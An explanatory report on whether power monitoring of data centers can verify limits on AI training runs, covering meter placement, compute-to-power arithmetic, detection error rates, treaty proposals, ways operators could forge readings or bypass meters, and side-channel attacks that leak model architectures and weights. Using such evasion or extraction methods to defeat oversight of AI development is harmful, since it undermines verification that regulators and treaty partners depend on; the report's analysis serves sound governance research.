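# Whether Power Monitoring Can Verify Limits on AI Training or Only Screen for Large Runs

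## What a power reading can tell a verifier

Power monitoring, in AI governance, means measuring the electricity that AI chips draw in order to learn what their operators are doing. Developers build the largest AI models in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips. The chips draw power as they calculate, so months of calculation show up in the building's electricity use. If companies or governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, an outsider with a meter might be able to check whether they complied.

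Training builds or changes a model, while inference runs a finished one, for example to answer a user's question. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that the company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The United States and the European Union have used such thresholds to trigger reporting and testing duties, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

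The operator runs the chips, and the verifier (a regulator, a treaty body or a rival government) checks from outside that the operator follows the rules. A declared site is a data center whose existence and chips the operator has reported to the verifier. An undeclared site is one the operator has kept from the verifier.

### Why outsiders would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Companies under a domestic rule face similar but milder pressure from competitors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses "verify" to mean that nations can detect non-compliance, ideally before the violator has gained any meaningful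 advantage. It also assumes that one party is actively trying to hide something, which makes verification much harder than it would be if every party were honest.

Limits on AI development became a subject of public debate in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly, and that outside evaluators embedded in each company were the key to verifying any commitment to do so. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation but still rejected a full pause. Anthropic postponed the main training stage of its next model from November to January, and within hours the heads of OpenAI suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*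 (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that Amodei would rather block models that cross capability thresholds than cap computation. But the case for pacing that ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats as the most representative so far includes limits on compute.

Talks between the United States and China have so far included no limit on AI training that either side could verify. The two countries agreed in September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its announced agenda is an alert channel for serious incidents and an exchange of testing practices (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate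 on safety, while Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

### Where to put the meter

A verifier can measure a data center's electricity use at four places. Meters placed deeper inside the data center provide more detail but require the verifier to have more access.

The grid connection is the outermost point where power can be measured. A meter there gives one figure for the whole site, including the chips, cooling plant and office lights. The utility usually owns the meter, so a verifier can ask the utility for the data. Wasil and colleagues note that grid data could also be obtained through espionage. Billing meters commonly total energy over intervals of minutes to an hour, which is short enough to reveal a large new load but far too long to show anything that happens within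 a second. A grid meter also misses power that never crosses the grid. For example, Epoch AI describes plans for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to run at first on its own gas generation and connect to the grid later.

Facility-level power monitoring measures all the electricity that enters a data center, at the grid connection or at the main feeds behind it. Inside the site, the operator's own feeds carry power to each hall, row of racks and cooling unit. Meters on these feeds can detect on-site generation, separate the power used for computing from the power used for cooling, and show which hall is busy. The verifier needs access to the site to install them, and must then confirm that no unmetered cable runs alongside the metered feeds.

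A fast meter at facility level can detect a rhythm in the power draw as well as measure the total. Large models are usually trained on thousands of chips that calculate in step, exchange results and start the next round, so the site's draw rises and falls with each round. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, it worked with a meter that samples at least twice a second (2 Hz), just fast enough to resolve a one-second cycle. They describe the instrument as modest, but it differs from a billing meter.

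A verifier can fit its own off-chip sensor to the power supply of a single server or chip. Researchers often use a Rogowski coil, a loop that closes around a conductor and picks up changes in current without breaking the circuit. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, sampled the power of one Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second with such a probe. Most of the signal from AI work was below about 20 kHz, which corresponds to events some 50 microseconds long. At that resolution an observer can make out single steps of the program. Training stood out most at the optimizer update, when the program writes its corrections into the model.

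The advantage of such a sensor is that its measurements reach the verifier without passing through any chips or software that the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) makes this point about physical sensors in general. But the sensor still sits in the operator's building, so someone has to secure it against tampering.

The innermost source of power readings is the chip's own counters. Nvidia's chips report their power draw and temperature through a software interface called NVML, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only these readings to separate training from inference and other work, without slowing the chips. The verifier gets a separate reading for every chip without installing any hardware. The readings refresh roughly ten times a second, which is much slower than a probe but much faster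 than a billing meter. But they pass through software that the operator controls, so a verifier who distrusts the operator has little reason to trust them.

Success at one of these points does not imply success at another. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single chip, while Kimpson and colleagues simulated a whole facility. When one cable supplies thousands of chips, changes in power draw that happen in unison add up, and much of the rest averages out. The brief features that reveal training on one chip may therefore be undetectable in the total, while the slow, regular power swings of a synchronized run may be clearer there than on any single chip.

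### From FLOP to megawatts

How large a load should a verifier look for? Take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the Nvidia H100, the chip in which researchers commonly express the size of a cluster. Its nominal peak is about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real work falls short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another, and the share they achieve is the utilization. At 40% utilization each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the rest is division:

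- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 8.64 × 10^6 seconds (100 days) ≈ 29,000 chips
- 29,000 chips × 1.0 to 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 29 to 40 MW

The 1.0 to 1.4 kW per chip includes its share of the server, network and cooling. Both this range and the 40% utilization are working assumptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) assumes 50% utilization when estimating training costs on a newer chip. Epoch AI gives more than 100 kW for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, or about 1.4 kW per chip before cooling. Grok 4's training run provides a rough check on the assumed throughput. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, they would need 145 days to reach 5 × 10^26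 FLOP, which is a plausible length for such a run.

The answer moves a good deal with the inputs. The table takes 1.2 kW per chip and keeps the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

| Utilization | Duration | H100 chips | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 days | 29,000 | 35 MW |
| 20% | 100 days | 58,000 | 69 MW |
| 60% | 100 days | 19,000 | 23 MW |
| 40% | 30 days | 96,000 | 116 MW |
| 40% | 200 days | 14,500 | 17 MW |
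| 40% | 365 days | 7,900 | 9.5 MW |

Spreading a training run over a longer period lowers its average power draw but not the total energy it uses. If C is the computation, w the power per chip, R the peak rate and u the utilization, the run uses C × w ÷ (R × u) of energy. For the case above, that is about 70 to 97 gigawatt-hours, whether the run takes one month or twelve. A verifier who watches only for large loads can overlook a run spread over many months. Adding up energy over a year gives a steadier measure, though utilization affects both power and energy.

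The power a training run draws also depends on the generation of chip. Epoch AI estimates a capacity of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second for the Abilene site, which its builder plans to grow to 1.2 GW. That is 0.6 kW for each H100's worth of computing. On such hardware, at the same utilization, the 100-day run would draw about 17 MW.

Whether 35 MW is conspicuous depends on where it appears. A new load of that size is hard to explain away at a site with no declared data center, but it is only 3% of the total at a declared 1.2 GW campus. The compute threshold matters even more than location. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval from 10^22 FLOP upward. By the same arithmetic, a 100-day run at 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 H100s and 0.3 to 0.4 MW, roughly what 35 racks in a conventional data center use. A run at 10^22 FLOP needs three chips,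 too few to detect from any facility-level reading of total power.

### Four different questions

Verifying compliance involves several questions, and a power reading bears on each differently. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs. Baker and colleagues divide the task into three checks: that declared work is what the operator claims, that all use of known data centers is accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. For power monitoring, it helps to ask four questions.

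A verifier searching for unreported sites has no sensors inside them and must rely on electricity data from outside, read together with other intelligence. Scher and colleagues list power consumption monitoring as one of several ways to locate chips, along with supply-chain tracking, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

Every operation uses energy, so a site's total energy use limits how much computation it can have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses this fact to derive an upper bound on hidden computation. A site that used 10 gigawatt-hours cannot have done the H100 run worked out above, but a higher total, such as 100 gigawatt-hours, doesn't show what the site computed. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy measurements to catch only large violations, given the error in converting energy to FLOP.

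For Scher and colleagues, chip monitoring begins with whether a workload is training, because their treaty allows people to go on using existing models. Total energy use can't answer this, since a busy inference service can draw as much as a training run. The verifier needs to see how power draw changes over time, which requires a fast meter or a sensor at the chip. On a single H200, Gargiulo and Kulp separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using models their classifier had not seen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, because developers now get more capability from computation at inference time and from adapting finished models.

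A verifier may not be able to tell from a power reading whether the chips ran the declared training. An operator may have permission for one run and carry out another of the same size on the same chips. The two could draw nearly the same power, because they differ only in data and purpose. Baker and colleagues therefore pair power sensors with re-execution, in which the verifier reruns part of the declared work on trusted machines to check that it is what the operator said. The sensors then only have to confirm that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

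In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a model to the current a chip draws during declared, permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged readings that did not fit. The model needed no examples of forbidden training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training he recorded, including disguised training. This is strong evidence that a sensor can detect training when the permitted work includes none, but it leaves open whether a sensor can tell a licensed training run from an unlicensed one.

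### Screens and verification layers

A screen selects cases for closer inspection but proves nothing by itself. LawAI describes compute thresholds this way, as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. A verification layer must give substantial evidence of compliance even when the operator tries to cheat. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each meant to be able to verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. One of these layers uses off-chip analog sensors, including power meters, but only in combination with re-execution and other analysis. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

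The difference comes down to error rates. Let d be the share of violations that a test detects, f the share of honest cases in which it raises a false alarm, and p the share of sites that were in violation to begin with. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

When the operator made no attempt to hide, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of simulated training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one site in a hundred is cheating, about 49% of this test's alarms are genuine. Half the inspections would therefore find something, which makes the test a very good screen but a poor basis for accusing a government. Against the most effective disguise they tried, a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This test misses more runs, but about 90% of its alarms are genuine if one site in a hundred is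 cheating. If only one in a thousand is, about 47% are genuine.

A screen can have any false-alarm rate that inspectors have time to follow up, provided it rarely misses the violations it is meant to find. A verification layer needs a false-alarm rate well below the share of sites likely to be cheating, and a low miss rate against an operator who knows the method. The low miss rate is harder to establish because an operator who finds a disguise that works will use it again the next day, so misses will cluster. If misses were independent, an 87% daily detection rate would make a 100-day violation almost impossible to hide.

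The false-alarm rate must be even lower when a verifier monitors many chips. Kimpson's chip-level monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on all 29,000 chips in the worked example would raise about 3,300 false alarms an hour. A verifier could reasonably act only on alarms that many chips raise together, because a large training run occupies many chips at once. The error rate that matters for a facility is the rate for this pooled rule, which a verifier cannot determine from a recording of one chip.

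## The main views and where they part

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give power readings in a verified agreement. Some treat them as evidence in their own right, some as a coarse screen, and some as useful only when the operator has declared its work and the verifier can rerun part of it. These views don't belong to separate groups of researchers. Peter Barnett co-wrote both the survey by Wasil and colleagues, which includes energy monitoring among its methods, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which uses power readings for some tasks and not for others. Mauricio Baker is the first author of the report on six verification layers and co-wrote *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, which tests how much power readings can show on their own.

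### The case for giving power real weight

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* describes power as the physical measurement most directly linked to computation, because every operation uses energy. An operator can encrypt the traffic between its chips and swear its staff to secrecy, but neither step reduces the power its chips draw.

Electricity is also practical to measure because utilities already meter large sites. A verifier could start without waiting for redesigned chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

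A power meter also does not rely on the chip's own readings, which an operator can spoof or replay, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. It does not collect code, training data or user messages. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is generally less sensitive.

Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring as a national technical means, the arms-control term for a method a state can use without the other side's permission. A state would measure or otherwise obtain the total energy reaching a site, convert it into an approximate number of operations, and divide by the time to get operations per second. It could then compare that rate with the agreement's limit on data center size. The method suits a size limit particularly well because a site cannot run more chips than it can power.

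Economists have compared China's reported GDP growth with its energy use and taken the discrepancy as a sign that the official figures exaggerated growth. Wasil and colleagues argue that the same principle could expose unauthorized data centers, since computation depends directly on energy.

The precedent is encouraging, but it supports less than it first seems to. The economists had an official figure to check, and the energy data only made it look wrong, whereas a verifier looking at an undeclared site has no figure to check. The ratio of energy to output can also change without any deception. An economy that moves from steelmaking into services grows with less energy per unit of output, and a data center that upgrades its chips gets more computation from each kilowatt-hour.

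The draft treaty contains a more concrete plan for acting on power readings. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They reason that a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which satellites can see. An operator could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible. Under the plan, unusually high power use would be grounds for an in-person inspection. Inspectors might, for example, visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data center.

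The draft rates power readings very useful to foreign verifiers looking for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which would draw about 12 MW at 1.2 kW per chip. It rates them only somewhat useful to domestic authorities looking for the same clusters. For clusters of 1,000 or fewer, it gives them no role and relies on other methods, such as sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. Power readings therefore leave a wide gap, because the draft requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. By the draft's figures, a cluster of 1,000 could reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

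Inspectors also have to be able to follow up an anomalous reading. Under the draft, a country must admit them to a suspected site within 24 hours once the treaty's executive council calls for a challenge inspection. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection in its own territory. The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, unless the council agrees to change the number. That is plenty if power readings produce only a handful of suspected sites, but far too few if every unexplained industrial load counts as one.

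### The case for a coarse screen

Skeptics accept the physics of power monitoring but question how much a verifier can infer from the measurements. A site's load in megawatts does not show what the site computed, or even whether it computed anything.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by engineering readiness. It rates facility-level power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection. It rates identifying AI work specifically as "near-term", meaning that this still needs engineering effort, and the verifier would have to combine power data with other signals. The paper argues that facility power alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling.

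A training run's power use can look unremarkable. The paper's example of the sustained high power of AI training is BLOOM, a language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kW, less than two racks of newer AI chips use.

Larger loads stand out more but are not much easier to attribute. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that hundreds of data centers draw that much and that the size of the load does not identify the ones used for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, cites a 2024 figure that more than 80% of data centers' power went to work other than AI. AI's share has probably grown since, but a verifier that starts from facilities will still spend much of its effort on sites without AI chips, some of which run classified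 government networks. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips instead.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly argue that the methods a state can use without the other side's cooperation can reveal the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power infrastructure, but not reliably the details of what it computes. They are optimistic about verification in general, and think states could verify rules on data-center computation within a few years if they made a serious effort. But one scheme they describe would need more than power monitoring, because it relies on purpose-built verification hardware inside data centers and a jointly verified data center that runs the checks.

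The objection that dangerous work may need little power would hold even with better meters. The draft treaty bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilization, 29 H100s could do that much training in 100 days while drawing about 35 kW, roughly a third of what one rack of newer chips draws. Harack and colleagues plan for a world in which developers can spread training over many data centers with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms get far more capability from the same computation. A verifier would then have to watch small sites as well as large ones, and a small site's total load is very weak evidence of what its computers are doing.

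Wasil and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and they write that detecting unauthorized training runs may call for more precise energy monitoring. So the site-level method they describe is mainly a check on how big a data center is, and much less on what runs inside it. They also compare a good verification regime to a stack of Swiss cheese, in which each method covers holes in the others. Neither they nor Scher and colleagues would rely on power monitoring alone to verify a treaty.

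Power monitoring would improve on current practice even if it served only as a rough screen for large runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on computation figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

### The case for joining power to declarations

Operators could also tell the verifier what their chips are doing. Power readings would then be needed only to check whether the declared work accounts for the energy used, rather than to determine what a site computed.

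MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work gives three example ways to check that a data center is not doing large-scale training. The site can log its chips' activity for later audit. The verifier can rerun a fraction of that activity on hardware both sides trust. The verifier can also classify workloads from outside, using power draw, network bandwidth and similar signals. Temporary access to sample workloads would make outside monitoring much more effective, because the verifier could learn which patterns go with innocuous work at that site. But MIRI warns that indirect methods are hard to make robust against cheating, especially as algorithms become more efficient and developers get better at distributed training.

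Baker and colleagues would combine re-execution with a form of bookkeeping that they call compute accounting. The verifier reruns random segments of the declared work to see whether the results come out approximately the same, then checks whether that work adds up to the sensors' estimate of everything the chips did. Three kinds of discrepancy would be suspicious:

- the declared work ran more slowly than it needed to;
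- the chips used more power than the declared work requires;
- the detailed pattern of the power draw, or of another physical signal, differs from what the declared work should produce.

Re-execution and power readings make up for each other's weaknesses. Re-execution can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. A power meter covers everything the chips did but, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* acknowledges, it cannot confirm that the declared work ran.

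Suppose a site's meters record 100 gigawatt-hours over 100 days, and the verifier confirms that the declared work accounts for 92. The other 8 gigawatt-hours are enough for about 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilization and 1.2 kW per chip. That is a tenth of a 10^26 threshold but ten times the draft treaty's limit. Even a 2% error in the accounts could conceal 2 gigawatt-hours, or about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still above the treaty's limit. The same gap would conceal more computation if the hidden work used less energy per operation than the declared work.

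Baker and colleagues accept this limitation. They expect off-chip methods to suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small fraction of undeclared computation. That probably means the early years of an agreement, because over time developers need less computation to reach a given capability and have more of it available.

Compute accounting is also hard to set up. Keeping the margin of error small may require one sensor for every data-center AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. The verifier would probably also need a separate trusted cluster for the re-execution, and further tests to catch an operator who fakes results instead of computing them.

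Baker and colleagues see much less value in using power only to classify workloads as development or deployment. They list it as a supplement because the information is "too coarse-grained" to meet any of their verification goals in full. The experiments so far are consistent with their preference for combining methods. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that power alone limits hidden computation only weakly, and that re-execution tightens the limit considerably. Kimpson's chip-level monitor also starts from the declared work but does not rerun any of it.

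None of this helps with an undeclared site, where the verifier has no declared work to check.

### Disagreements that disappear on inspection

Several of these claims are compatible once it is clear where power was measured and what question was being asked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a facility's total power use cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, while Gargiulo and Kulp made that distinction on a single chip. Both can be right, because the facility total mixes many jobs and is harder to interpret. Kimpson and colleagues, for example, model a data center's load as one dominant job, either training or inference, on top of a background of smaller training and fine-tuning jobs.

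The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers rates power monitoring as very useful for finding large clusters, while their summary doubts that indirect methods can show that known chips are not training. These judgments don't conflict, because they concern different tasks, and the draft is just as cautious about the second. It says that measurements at a data center's perimeter give only "some clues" and that reasonable assurance would probably take a combination of cameras, inspectors, on-chip mechanisms and other checks.

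How useful power monitoring is also depends on the rule being verified. Baker and colleagues call workload classification too coarse partly because they want to verify rules against specific types of development or deployment. Power readings are better suited to a rule that bans all large-scale training at an inference site than to one that licenses some runs, because under a ban the verifier mostly needs to distinguish training from inference.

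Power readings are most convincing when chips are supposed to be off. The draft treaty requires operators to switch chips off if the verifier cannot otherwise be sure what they are doing, and inspectors or some other approved method must then keep confirming that they stay off. Trusted meters on every supply line, including backup power, would be almost enough to confirm this on their own. Because the reading should be near zero, it does not matter that other industries draw similar loads or that energy use is a poor guide to FLOP.

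### Where the views really part

The disagreements that remain are about facts nobody has established yet, and measurements or trials could settle most of them.

- How much computation can an operator hide within a site's energy total if it controls the chips, the software and the pace of work? If the answer is a few percent, power readings could support a limit near 10^26 FLOP at many sites. If an operator can hide as much as it declares, they remain a screen. Trials on whole halls of servers, with one team hiding work and another looking for it, would give a figure.
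- Can a verifier recognize a large training run at the main feed of a working data center when the operator is disguising it? The evidence so far comes from simulated facilities and single chips. Recordings from real facilities, analyzed by people who do not know what was running, would be much better evidence.
- How many innocent sites would a search of electricity data flag for every real violation? Researchers could run the search in a country whose data centers they already know, then count the misses and false alarms. Twenty inspections a year might or might not be enough.
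- Can a meter be fast enough to recognize training without exposing secrets? The same recordings could go to a team that tries to extract details of the operator's models from them.
- How little computation does a dangerous model need, and how much efficiency do developers lose by training it across scattered sites? If such models keep needing 10^26 FLOP in one place, large loads will remain worth watching. If 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP is enough, a verifier will need to be inside the building or to know where the chips are.
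- How many violations does a power sensor catch that declarations and re-execution miss? Running the same trial with and without sensors would show whether they justify the cost of installing them on thousands of racks or millions of chips.

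## Whether power monitoring is cheap, hard to fake and private

No single power-monitoring instrument is clearly cheap, hard for operators to fake and able to keep trade secrets private while also revealing much about what the chips did. Supporters claim the first three advantages for power monitoring, and each claim is true of some instrument. A billing meter is cheap and exposes little private information, but it shows little beyond total energy. A fast probe on every chip shows far more, but it costs more, needs closer guarding and records signals that may contain secrets.

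### What it costs

Published prices for a complete system, with installation, tamper protection and inspections, are hard to find, so the nearest substitute is the number of devices needed. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center. A verifier could also put a meter on the unit that distributes power to each server. Measuring each chip precisely may mean redesigning the server to fit an interposer, a part that sits between the chip and its power supply. At eight chips to a server, the 29,000 chips in the worked example would need a few meters for the whole site, about 3,600 to measure each server, or 29,000 to measure each chip.

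Simple power meters are ordinary consumer products. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used a smart plug to check the power that one desktop computer reported on 49 workloads.

Fast probes cost more, partly because they produce so much data. At Gargiulo and Kulp's sampling rate and two bytes a sample, 29,000 probes would produce about 5 exabytes in 100 days, far too much to store. Each probe would need a small computer beside it to analyze the signal as it arrives, and the verifier would have to secure that computer too. The probe responds only to fluctuations faster than 34 Hz, not to steady current, so a verifier who wants to know the energy used as well as the kind of work would also need an energy meter.

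On-chip counters need no extra hardware and do not slow the chips. More detailed software monitoring takes far more computing time. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method based on a debugging tool that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to running time, so a job takes at least 13 times as long. But the counters remove the need for extra hardware only if the verifier trusts their readings.

Inspections are a recurring cost that may well exceed the price of the meters. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe would probably need continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. A cheaper arrangement may be enough for the building as a whole. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data center's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to stop anyone moving chips in or out unseen, if both sides could monitor them, and that this could be ready in under two years.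 A lower compute threshold also makes enforcement more expensive because more actors are able to break the agreement, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out.

Random checks could reduce the cost of inspection. Suppose an operator has tampered with the meters on 1% of the 3,600 servers. Those 36 servers hold about 290 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors who examine 300 meters at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad meter, provided tampering always leaves a trace. If the operator had tampered with fewer meters, inspectors would need to examine more than 300 to have the same chance of finding one.

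### How an operator could cheat

An operator can evade power monitoring by forging a reading, supplying the chips with power that bypasses the meter, or running undeclared work while the meter reads correctly. Each method requires a different defense.

On-chip counters are the easiest to forge, but how much that matters depends on who is under suspicion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* distinguishes a cloud customer, who controls only their own programs, from an operator, who controls the whole machine. A cloud company can read the counters at a level below its customers' programs, so they may already be good enough for a domestic rule that cloud companies help to enforce, but they are not good enough when the cloud company or its government is the suspect.

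In that case the verifier needs a trusted reading path, meaning a route from the sensor in the chip to the verifier that the operator cannot alter. Rahman and Tajdari give three requirements:

- The monitor must read the counters from a protected source, such as a secure area of the chip's firmware. Otherwise the operator's software can return invented values.
- The chip must sign each reading with a key built into the hardware and include a fresh code from the verifier. Otherwise the operator can replay yesterday's innocent readings.
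- The chip must prove that it started the genuine monitoring software. Otherwise the operator can install a version that labels everything as permitted.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that tamper-resistant reading paths and verified monitoring software do not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the existing counters as the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because chipmakers designed them for debugging. A verifier who distrusts the operator would therefore have to pay for new secure hardware to rely on the counters.

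A counter that nobody has tampered with may still be inaccurate. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the A100 chip's energy counter, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* takes its 5% tolerance from the documentation for much older chips. Random errors average out over a long run, but a consistent bias does not. At a site that uses 100 gigawatt-hours, a meter that always reads 5% low would miss 5 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the earlier assumptions.

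*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes that off-chip measurements come from a trusted meter, one whose readings the operator cannot forge. In a real data center, the verifier would have to secure the meter and find every route through which power reaches the chips. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may need to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

This problem exists even for a single card. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around all the positive wires of the chip's auxiliary supply, but a card of that type can also draw some power through its slot. In a building, inspectors would have to trace generators, batteries and every cable between halls. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the metered power with the cooling equipment, the wiring and the heat the site gives off. This check is sound because nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so if a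 bypass supplies an extra tenth of the power, the cooling plant has to remove about a tenth more heat. But the check is rough, and a small bypass could fall within its margin of error.

A utility's billing meter is harder for a company to falsify, since the company would have to deceive the utility or bribe someone there. This protection is unreliable for verifying a treaty, because a state suspected of violating the treaty may own the utility and its meters.

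A power meter can be tamper-proof, meaning it resists interference, or tamper-evident, meaning it only shows that interference took place. Baker and colleagues consider tamper-proofing much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Wasil and colleagues also cite the agency's custom-made seals as a precedent. Tamper evidence seems the realistic choice for power meters, but a broken seal is only useful if someone checks it before the violator has finished training.

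A seal can't stop an operator from running undeclared work on accurately metered power. So although a well-guarded reading may be hard to fake, an operator can still mislead a verifier about what the power was used for.

### What the signals give away

Most of the evidence on secrecy comes from security researchers trying to steal information such as a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), its weights (the numbers set during training) and the text that users send it.

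A model's architecture leaks most readily. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered it with a cheap magnetic sensor on a chip's power cable, in much the same place a verifier's clamp would go. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at a security conference in 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues instead used an antenna to pick up the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They say this method can extract a complete architecture from several meters away, even through walls. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports an accuracy of up to 97.6% for the layer structure. If the method works in a crowded server hall, an inspector with a concealed antenna is a risk whether or not anyone installs a power probe.

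Weights are much harder to recover. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes an attack that recovered them from the electromagnetic emissions of an edge GPU, a small chip for use outside data centers. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of attack to Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the arithmetic in large language models. They placed a probe directly over the exposed silicon of another small chip and took 20 billion samples a second, or about 22 per clock cycle. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts from known inputs how the signal should vary, and keeps the guess that best fits the recordings. Because each weight is used in many calculations, combining them reduced the number of recordings needed.

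Horvath and colleagues targeted a network of two layers with 32 small filters each. They accept that extraction is hard for a frontier model, which has billions or trillions of weights spread over many chips. But they point out that if a company has adapted a public model by changing a small set of weights, a thief needs to extract only that set. In work they describe as exploratory, they also recorded a language model running on a gaming card from 100 cm away, through glass, and found signs of its settings and weights in the signal.

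This attack requires both the operator's inputs and very fast recordings of the original run. A verifier who reruns declared work on a trusted cluster has to use those inputs. A scheme that combines re-execution with fast sensors should therefore keep the inputs and the recordings apart.

User text may be at risk too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed user text from "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks reveals much of the text. A power probe on an inference server could therefore compromise the public's privacy as well as the company's.

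On-chip counters are less intrusive, but they still pose some privacy risk. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine counters "content-agnostic" because none of them reads weights, training data or code, but an observer may still infer things the counters don't measure directly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites work in which a program used power and energy counters to recover the architecture of a model running on the same machine. The counter for memory in use also roughly indicates a model's size, even when a monitor reads it only once a second.

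A facility meter exposes the least, but a fast one can still reveal information about a model's size that competitors would like to have. Suppose it shows that a run on 29,000 chips takes one second per training step. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run uses about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per step. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one weight) for each token (a word or part of one), so the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens per step is about 2 × 10^18. That fits 500 billion parameters and 4 million tokens, or a trillion parameters and 2 million tokens, so the meter reading alone doesn't determine either number.

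### Keeping the useful part of the signal

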